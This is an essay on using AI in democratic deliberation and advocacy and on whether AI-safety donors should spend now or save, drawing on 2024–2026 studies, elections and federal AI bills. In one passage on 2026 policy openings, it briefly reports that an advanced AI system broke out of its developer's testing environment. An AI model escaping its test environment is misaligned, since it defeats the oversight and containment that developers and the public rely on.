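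Another survey suggests much more enthusiasm. Of 2,769 Europeans surveyed, 51% supported reducing the number of national legislators and giving those seats to an algorithm, according to The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI*. Among people aged 25 to 34, support was above 60%. The headline overstates the result, since the question was about only some of the seats and, with ordinary sampling error, the true figure could be slightly below half. Support is still surprisingly high, but it is easy to support the idea in a survey. When an "AI Mayor" ran in a real election in 2022, it received only 516 votes, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*.

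These studies asked citizens about making decisions or taking part in discussions. A legislator might accept testimony from an AI system more readily, because witnesses don't make the decisions, or less readily, because legislators often invite witnesses to hear about their firsthand experience.

### The Habermas Machine

Many people who have used AI to write a statement for their group have preferred the result to a statement that a person wrote. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions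 to simulate an election and shows the group the most successful drafts. Members rank these, criticize the winner and then rank revised versions.

To compare AI with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. They trained the mediators and paid them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The AI's statements averaged 126 words to the mediators' 105, but members still agreed with the AI's statements more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing the group's opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

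The discussions also brought people closer together. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side of an issue rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions didn't converge. The system's statements also reflected minority opinions. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. The main results held up in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status.

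This supports only limited conclusions about human mediators. The mediators were not professionals, and groups could not criticize the mediators' drafts. Groups converged about as much in the rounds that human mediators won as in the other rounds, so the convergence may be due to mediation rather than to AI.

The study is good evidence that people will let AI put their views into words. But the participants wrote the opinions, criticized the drafts and voted on the results, so the statement's authority came from them. If the 400 families used the system to write the testimony, they would supply the experience and authorize the text, and AI would draft it. The mother could then read the testimony and answer for it.

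The result may also be compatible with the AI penalty. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* asked people about something most of them had never tried, while everyone in the Habermas Machine study had already agreed to take part. People may dislike the idea of AI mediation and still like the statement it produces. A campaign could therefore have a parent invite the other families and use AI only after they had joined.

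*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that a system built to maximize agreement may conflict with real deliberation, which Habermas never thought should aim at consensus. If 30 of the 400 families want to ban chatbots for children instead of testing them, a statement that nearly everyone can accept may leave out their view, and the committee would never hear it. A separate vote on the ban or a dissenting statement would solve that problem.

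*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the original study, acknowledges that participants who never meet may not develop trust and empathy, and that nobody yet knows whether people need these to produce a good proposal or to carry it out. Carrying out the proposal matters more for a campaign, because families who have only exchanged text with an AI system may approve an excellent statement and then fail to support one another when the bill runs into trouble.

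### Whether personal testimony moves legislators

Researchers have seldom tested directly whether someone like the mother changes legislators' minds. The closest experiments used emails and written briefs instead of live witnesses, and measured interest or stated support instead of votes.

*The power of lived experience in optimizing US policymakers' engagement* (Long, Loria and colleagues, 2024) reports five randomized trials in which the researchers emailed fact sheets about substance use to federal and state policymakers. Each trial involved between 5,946 and 11,212 emails, and the recipients had already shown an interest in the subject (Brennen, 2025, *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*). In the first two trials, recipients clicked on the fact sheet more often if the sender described their own experience with substance use, or their reasons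 for studying it, than if the email contained no story. In later trials, telling someone else's story did not increase engagement and sometimes reduced it. Long suspects that policymakers see such stories as inauthentic.

This is the best evidence that the effect of lived experience depends on who is speaking and not just on the words. However, the two kinds of story appeared in different trials, so the comparison between them is weaker than the comparison with emails that had no story. Clicks are also weak evidence of how someone will vote. A false first-person story written by AI might get just as many clicks until somebody checked it, which is a reason for legislators to prefer a witness they can question.

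A story can also backfire. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, ran an experiment with 623 state legislators in late 2019. Some read about Alisha and Jason, a couple in Denver who couldn't find affordable childcare. Others read a plain argument for childcare policies, both the story and the argument, or nothing. The story didn't produce the increase in support that advocates expect. It also lowered legislators' intention to act on the policies (for example, by introducing one for debate) by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, compared with reading nothing. That drop was only just statistically significant, and the sample was about 8% of the legislators invited.

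The same story had increased support for childcare policies among the public. *The Personal is Political* (2025) found that personal accounts of abortion also persuaded members of the public. Legislators may be more skeptical because they hear stories constantly and use them for their own purposes. If so, the mother's testimony might do more good on the evening news than in the committee room, because voters who see it may contact their representatives.

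For many officials, where a witness lives may matter as much as the story. In *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, Dodson, Parks and colleagues (2024) showed 331 local officials each one of four versions of a brief on zoning and obesity. The officials rated the versions with stories no higher than the others. But 92% said data on local impact were important in deciding what to work on, and 92% said the same of constituents' needs and opinions. A mother from the chair's district would be a constituent as well as a witness, and AI could find the local data to go with her story.

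It also matters who in an office receives the material. The review *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers* describes one study in which staff preferred to use and share briefs built around stories, while legislators preferred statistics. In two other studies, testimonial or descriptive evidence worked as well as data, particularly when it concerned people who attract sympathy. The campaign could reasonably send the mother's story to the aides and a page of figures to the members. It has better reason to expect her story to get attention than to change anyone's position.

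### Human advocates without a mandate

The case for human advocates is weaker if they don't represent anyone either. Nobody elected the campaign's director, and donors can remove the director more easily than anyone else can. The mother's experience is real, but it may not be typical. Suppose the campaign interviewed 40 families and chose her because her story supported the bill. If 30 of those families mainly wanted age limits on chatbots, her testimony would mislead the committee about what the families wanted, even though everything she said was true.

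AI could help the campaign listen to everyone. A 20-minute interview with each of the 400 families would take an employee about 133 hours, while an AI system could do all the interviews in one evening, in any language. Tessler and colleagues suggest in their follow-up that AI could also ask questions to help people who find it hard to express their views. For large groups, they propose working in stages. A thousand people would form 100 groups of ten, each group would agree on a statement, and the system would then combine those statements ten at a time. People could check their own group's statement before it was merged into a larger one.

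AI may be least accurate about the people who most need this help. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who use non-standard English or another language, and that the final statement could then favor more articulate participants. They suggest showing people what the system predicts about them so they can correct it.

Experiences that AI collects can still affect an audience. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, used an AI interviewer to gather people's personal experiences of policy issues, then displayed those experiences alongside predicted support for each policy. In a randomized experiment, 181 people saw decisions that went against their preferences. Those who explored the display considered the decisions more legitimate and understood other people's views better. This could help people accept a fair decision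 they disagree with, but a government could also use it to make an unfair decision easier to accept.

Consultation can improve policy when people have enough time for it. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and advocates helped to redesign the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Patients and doctors widely praised the redesign, but it took 20 years. AI could shorten the drafting and summarizing, but participants would still have to read, write and come back as the discussion developed. Personal AI representatives like those in *Habermolt* could do some of that work. However, the more a participant leaves to the representative, the harder it is to say that the participant has agreed to the result.

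The 400 families could leave the interviews and drafting to AI and each spend ten minutes reading and voting on the final text, or about 67 hours in total. The mother could then tell the committee how many families had approved her statement and how many had not.

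## Whether trust and political openings can be bought late

The mother's testimony can help the campaign only if the committee holds a hearing, and the campaign doesn't choose the date. Even close observers disagreed about the timing in 2026. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially no chance left to act on AI before the November elections. A month later, Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the policy window "feels wide open". Both could be right, since Everett and Gold were describing a few weeks of congressional business and Hashim was describing what politicians had become willing to consider. A donor who saves is betting that more such openings will come, and that money given then can still buy what a group needs to use them.

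### Kingdon's account of policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, after 247 interviews about federal health and transport policy. He described three processes that run largely independently. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, often because of an accident or an alarming statistic. Specialists write proposals and revise them, sometimes for many years. Political conditions change through elections, shifts in public mood and pressure from interest groups. A window opens when a new problem or a political change gives officials a reason to act. Someone then has to connect the problem with an existing proposal and with politicians who want it, before officials' attention shifts.

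Kingdon called the people who make this connection policy entrepreneurs. He thought they needed some claim to a hearing, a lot of persistence, and either political connections or negotiating skill. They spend years "softening up" officials and specialists, so that a proposal is familiar by the time anyone needs it. AI labor could write a good proposal overnight, but it would still be new to officials.

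Some political openings come on a schedule, such as elections, program renewals, and Congress's annual defense bill. Others follow unplanned events. Michael Howlett's 1998 study of the Canadian parliament found evidence of both kinds. Even when an opening comes, policy often doesn't change. When Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 federal lobbying issues from around 2000, policy on most of them had not changed after four years, and a side's resources were only weakly related to whether it won.

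AI policy in 2026 had both predictable and unpredictable openings. Everyone knew the date of the midterm elections, but few people could have predicted the effect of Anthropic's April announcement of its Mythos model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says the model's cyberattack abilities produced a remarkable shift in how the Trump administration talked about AI. In July, an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment. In a press release from Representative Trahan's office that same week, Representative Erin Houchin cited the escape as a reason for new legislation.

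A donor who is saving money to spend later can plan for a scheduled political opening by hiring a year or two before it, but an unscheduled one requires people who are already in place. Suppose a crisis has a 20% chance each year of creating an opening that lasts six months, and a new group needs a year to hire staff and become known. The chance of at least one such opening in four years is 59%, and a donor who starts hiring when it begins will miss it. Keeping five people in place for all four years would cost $4 million, at $200,000 per person per year.

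Thomas Birkland's comparison of how Congress responded to earthquakes and hurricanes suggests what those people might accomplish. Scientists and engineers had organized around earthquakes and had proposals for limiting future damage. There was no comparable community for hurricanes at the time, and Congress focused more on relief. The pattern fits Kingdon's account, though earthquakes and hurricanes also differ in other ways.

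### What lets a Washington group use money well

Anton Leicht's 2026 essay *The Flood* is about the money that employees of AI companies are about to put into AI politics. He doubts that Washington is ready for it, and says a new organization that spends heavily without a reputation will meet suspicion. He lists three things that help: having already spent time and some money in Washington, recruiting senior people whom others trust, and having tested and revised messages. All three take time, and he thinks groups that want to be ready for the 2027 legislative fights and the presidential primaries need to start very soon.

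AI could shorten the last of these. It can write 200 versions of an argument in an hour, and a polling firm can test the best ones within days. A group would still have to learn which arguments hold up once opponents attack them. Senior people can be hired at any time, but there are few of them, and donors who become rich in the same year will compete to recruit them. They also insist on independence. Leicht expects experienced operatives to listen to donors on policy but not to take orders on tactics. A track record is the hardest to buy late, because an organization that opens in 2030 will have no history of keeping promises to senators before then.

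Leicht also suggests how donors could save and prepare at the same time. Those who can't yet sell their shares could announce what kind of work they will fund, so that operatives know there will be demand for it, while established foundations pay the first salaries. If seeding a group costs $3 million and lets other donors later put $50 million to good use, the early money is about 6% of the total. It would fall under MacAskill's exception for spending that makes later giving more effective.

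His larger complaint is that a few organizations with similar tactics control most of the channels for political money on AI safety. A Republican candidate may want to hear about AI risk but not from a group with Democratic roots, and a left-wing populist may refuse to deal with anyone funded by an AI company. In July 2026, Public First Action, an advocacy group that Anthropic has funded, started a $15 million project to win over Republicans and conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The project broadens the audience, but the money still comes through an organization that opponents already know how to attack.

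### Nineteen million dollars in Manhattan

The Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, on June 23, 2026, tested what heavy political spending could do. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, was a prominent supporter of AI regulation. Groups that favor AI safety rules, including Public First Action, spent $19 million supporting him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Leading the Future, a political committee backed by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent $8 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

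The safety groups outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, but Lasher was the retiring congressman's chosen successor, and a group backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Adding that to Leading the Future's $8 million makes the spending nearly even, at $19 million to $18 million. Lasher had also been the favorite from the start, so the result doesn't show that the money had no effect.

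The attacks may even have helped Bores a great deal. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin credits the backlash against the attacks. The $19 million in support could also explain the gain, and one race can't separate the two effects.

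A victory for Bores would probably have changed few votes, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety bill, and promised after the election to pursue much the same agenda on AI. But a member who makes AI their main cause does more than vote, and would have been an ideal recipient of the subsidy that Hall and Deardorff describe. Still, $19 million could also have funded the Center for AI Policy for almost 12 years at its old budget.

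Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a message to other politicians. Leading the Future wants them to expect trouble if they regulate AI without the industry, and Public First Action wants them to expect help. Leicht thinks many politicians learned to avoid the subject instead. He points out that opponents can offset a visible campaign with a fraction of its budget. If that is generally true, a donor who arrives late with ten times as much money may mostly attract more opposition.

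### The rejection of the Great American AI Act

Earlier that month, advocacy groups had shown that they could do a lot with little money if they were already well organized. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

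In return, the draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake". His group had started an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state before the draft came out. On June 18, more than 130 organizations, including a large union and several consumer groups, asked congressional leaders to reject the draft. In a letter quoted in Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), they argued that states were the only enforcers protecting the public from AI and that state laws did not conflict in the way the industry feared.

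An AI system could write such a letter in a minute. Collecting 130 signatures in 14 days was possible because Demand Progress had already led campaigns against earlier attempts to block state AI laws. The Senate had rejected one of those attempts 99 to 1 the previous summer. A new group without allies would have needed those two weeks to introduce itself to potential signers, even if its letter were better.

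Some people who worried about AI risk did not want the draft to fail. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework for AI safety yet proposed, but would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the override of state laws. Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks the safety groups bet that the terms would improve with time and tied themselves to allies who would never trade state laws for federal rules on catastrophic risk. Child safety groups and unions had joined to defend state laws, and few cared about the draft's safety provisions. Such a coalition can block a bill within days, but persuading it to accept a compromise could take much longer. A donor who disagreed with its strategy in June had no comparable coalition to fund instead.

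Leicht concedes that the draft was unlikely to pass anyway. He worries about the next legislator who cares about AI safety and has an unusual idea for a compromise, but remembers the advertisements against Trahan.

### Where the federal bills stand

The terms did improve. The sponsors broke up the draft and introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that seven weeks from draft to bill is very fast for Congress. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) considered the bill better than the draft but still objected to its limits on state law and its lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. Eleven other bills from the package cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11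 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported at about the same time that Democratic leaders seemed content to wait for the majority they expected to win.

They won both chambers in November. On November 19, Trahan announced that she would rewrite the bill to preserve stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By December 4, the FRONTIER Act had two serious rivals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, describes both. All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

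| Bill | Who tests the models | Main difference | 
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Can limit how fast capabilities grow |

The first two resemble the testing campaign's proposal. None of the three is law, and any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next one. Democrats will then have 56 senators, four short of the 60 they usually need to end debate, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also start only 18 months after it became law, so if it were signed in July 2027, they would start in January 2029.

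On the override of state laws, the critics got what they wanted after refusing to compromise for six months. The election and the summer's incidents may deserve more of the credit than their strategy does, and the country still has no federal law. The outcome also doesn't support saving money to spend later, because the groups that held out for better terms were paying staff, buying advertisements and meeting legislators the whole time.

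The executive branch is moving faster than Congress. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Decisions about which auditors qualify and what they may see could become the model for a later law. Many Anthropic employees can't sell most of their shares until the following spring, so only people whom someone else is already paying can influence these first decisions.

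### Limits that a larger fortune doesn't raise

The law caps some political spending regardless of the donor's wealth. For example, a person can give a federal candidate only about $7,000 per election cycle, and unused allowances don't carry over. A donor who gives the maximum to 50 candidates in both 2026 and 2028 can contribute about $700,000, while one who waits until 2028 can give those candidates only about half as much, even if the money has grown a hundredfold.

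A donor can give unlimited amounts to a super PAC, a committee that may campaign for a candidate but can't coordinate its spending with the candidate. But a super PAC gets less advertising for its money than a candidate does in the weeks before an election, when broadcasters must offer their lowest rates to candidates but not to super PACs. Hashim and colleagues also expect more competition in the 2028 campaign, with far more AI money than the midterms attracted.

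Tax law limits lobbying by charities, whose donors can deduct their gifts. Under the spending test that many charities choose, a group may spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. It may spend no more than a quarter of that allowance urging the public to contact legislators. If the testing campaign is a charity with a budget of $1 million, it can spend $175,000 on lobbying, including $43,750 on appeals to the public. A charity reaches the $1 million ceiling at a budget of $17 million, and a larger budget doesn't raise the limit.

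Private foundations can't earmark grants for lobbying, though they can give general support to a charity that lobbies. Groups registered under section 501(c)(4) have no ceiling on lobbying, but a saver who has already moved money into a charitable fund usually can't give it to them.

These rules measure lobbying in dollars spent, so the campaign has a reason to use AI labor. Suppose half of its $175,000 goes to preparing material for meetings with legislators. If AI cuts the cost of that preparation by 90%, the campaign has almost $79,000 more for the meetings. Balanced research and comments on an agency's proposed rules generally don't count as lobbying, so a charity can spend as much as it likes on the work that AI does best.

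### The arithmetic of waiting

A simple formula brings these considerations together. The value of waiting, relative to spending the same dollar now, is

M × d × s ÷ c

M is how many times the investment grows. The dilution factor, d, accounts for other donors and is 0.5 if their giving makes each later dollar half as useful. The factor s is the share of the work's effect that survives the delay, and c is the work's later cost divided by its cost today. A result above 1 favors waiting.

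The inputs below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose investments quadruple and dilution halves the value of each dollar. Analysis has half the effect if done later, but AI makes it ten times cheaper. Relationship work done later has only a fifth of the effect, because new staff have to build relationships from scratch, and it costs 50% more, because donors compete for the same experienced people.

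| Case | M | d | s | c | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Relationship work | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| Relationship work, very high returns | 100 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| Relationship work, other donors gain equally | 100 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| Either kind, after the window has closed | any | any | 0 | any | 0 |

With a fourfold return, the donor should wait to buy analysis but pay for relationships now. With a hundredfold return, the donor should wait to pay for relationships too, because the return makes up for doing the work very inefficiently. If the other inputs stay the same, the break-even point for relationship work is a 15-fold return. MacAskill and Davidson consider returns of 10 to 100 times plausible, and that range includes the break-even point, so people who agree on every other input could still disagree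 about whether to wait.

Carol N's argument about other donors amounts to setting d at 1/M. The growth then cancels out, leaving s ÷ c, which is 0.13 for relationship work. For analysis it is 5, so waiting is still better, but only because AI has made the work cheaper. If the decision is final before the money arrives, s is 0 and waiting achieves nothing at any rate of return.

The inputs are also connected. If everyone who owns AI shares becomes a hundred times richer, the price of a trusted lobbyist won't stay at 1.5 times today's. If it rises to 15 times, the result in the table's third case falls from 6.7 to 0.67. High returns also tend to come in futures where AI advances quickly and important decisions happen early. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, the return is tenfold and 10% of the effect survives. In the other, the return is twofold and 50% survives. A donor who estimates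 each input separately and multiplies the averages would get 6 × 0.3, or 1.8. But M × s is 1 in both futures, so the donor would overrate waiting by 80%.

Even for analysis, waiting is worthwhile only if someone can still use the results. On these numbers, it stops being worthwhile once the analysis keeps less than 5% of its effect, which could happen if a campaign let all its relationships lapse and had nobody to bring the reports to.

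### When arriving late works

Donors who favor saving can reply that political openings recur. Congress will consider AI again in 2028 and 2030 whatever it does in 2027, and more powerful technology should give it stronger reasons to act. Public opinion can also shift quickly. In June 2026, one polling firm ranked AI 29th among 39 issues by importance to voters. In November, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The two polls asked different questions, but a donor who judged AI hopeless as a political issue in June would have been wrong by November.

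Relationships lose value too. Every House committee has a new chair after the election, and a lobbyist who spent years getting to know a Republican chair must now get to know a Democratic one. If much of what a donor buys today will be gone by 2030, the donor loses less by waiting than it seems. Doubling s for relationship work to 0.4 raises the value of waiting from 0.27 to 0.53. That still favors spending now, but an eightfold return instead of a fourfold one would favor waiting.

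A crisis can also make newcomers influential within weeks. After a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, surviving students campaigned for stricter gun laws. Florida's governor signed a law 23 days after the shooting that raised the minimum age for buying a rifle from 18 to 21 and let courts take guns from people they judged dangerous. None of the students had a track record in politics, but they had the kind of standing that the mother has, which no donor could have bought for them. The legislature could also borrow ideas that others had spent years developing. Connecticut had passed the first law letting courts take guns from dangerous people in 1999. A late donor might do well by helping such newcomers if others had already done the years of policy work.

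Early laws can be bad, and a weak one can use up the demand for action. Hashim raised this objection in October to a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating, which he thought could close the political opening for stronger rules later. A weak law doesn't always have that effect. The Civil Rights Act of 1957 accomplished little by itself, but Congress passed much stronger laws in 1964 and 1965, after years of pressure from a movement that kept growing.

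Good laws can also be weakened after they pass. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and in May 2026 its governor signed a weaker replacement, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The original had not yet taken effect, so someone who paid for the campaign in 2024 got very little for the money. That is a fair reason to save money rather than spend it early. But the replacement also had to go through the legislature, and anyone who wanted to keep the testing requirements needed people in Denver that spring who knew the legislators.
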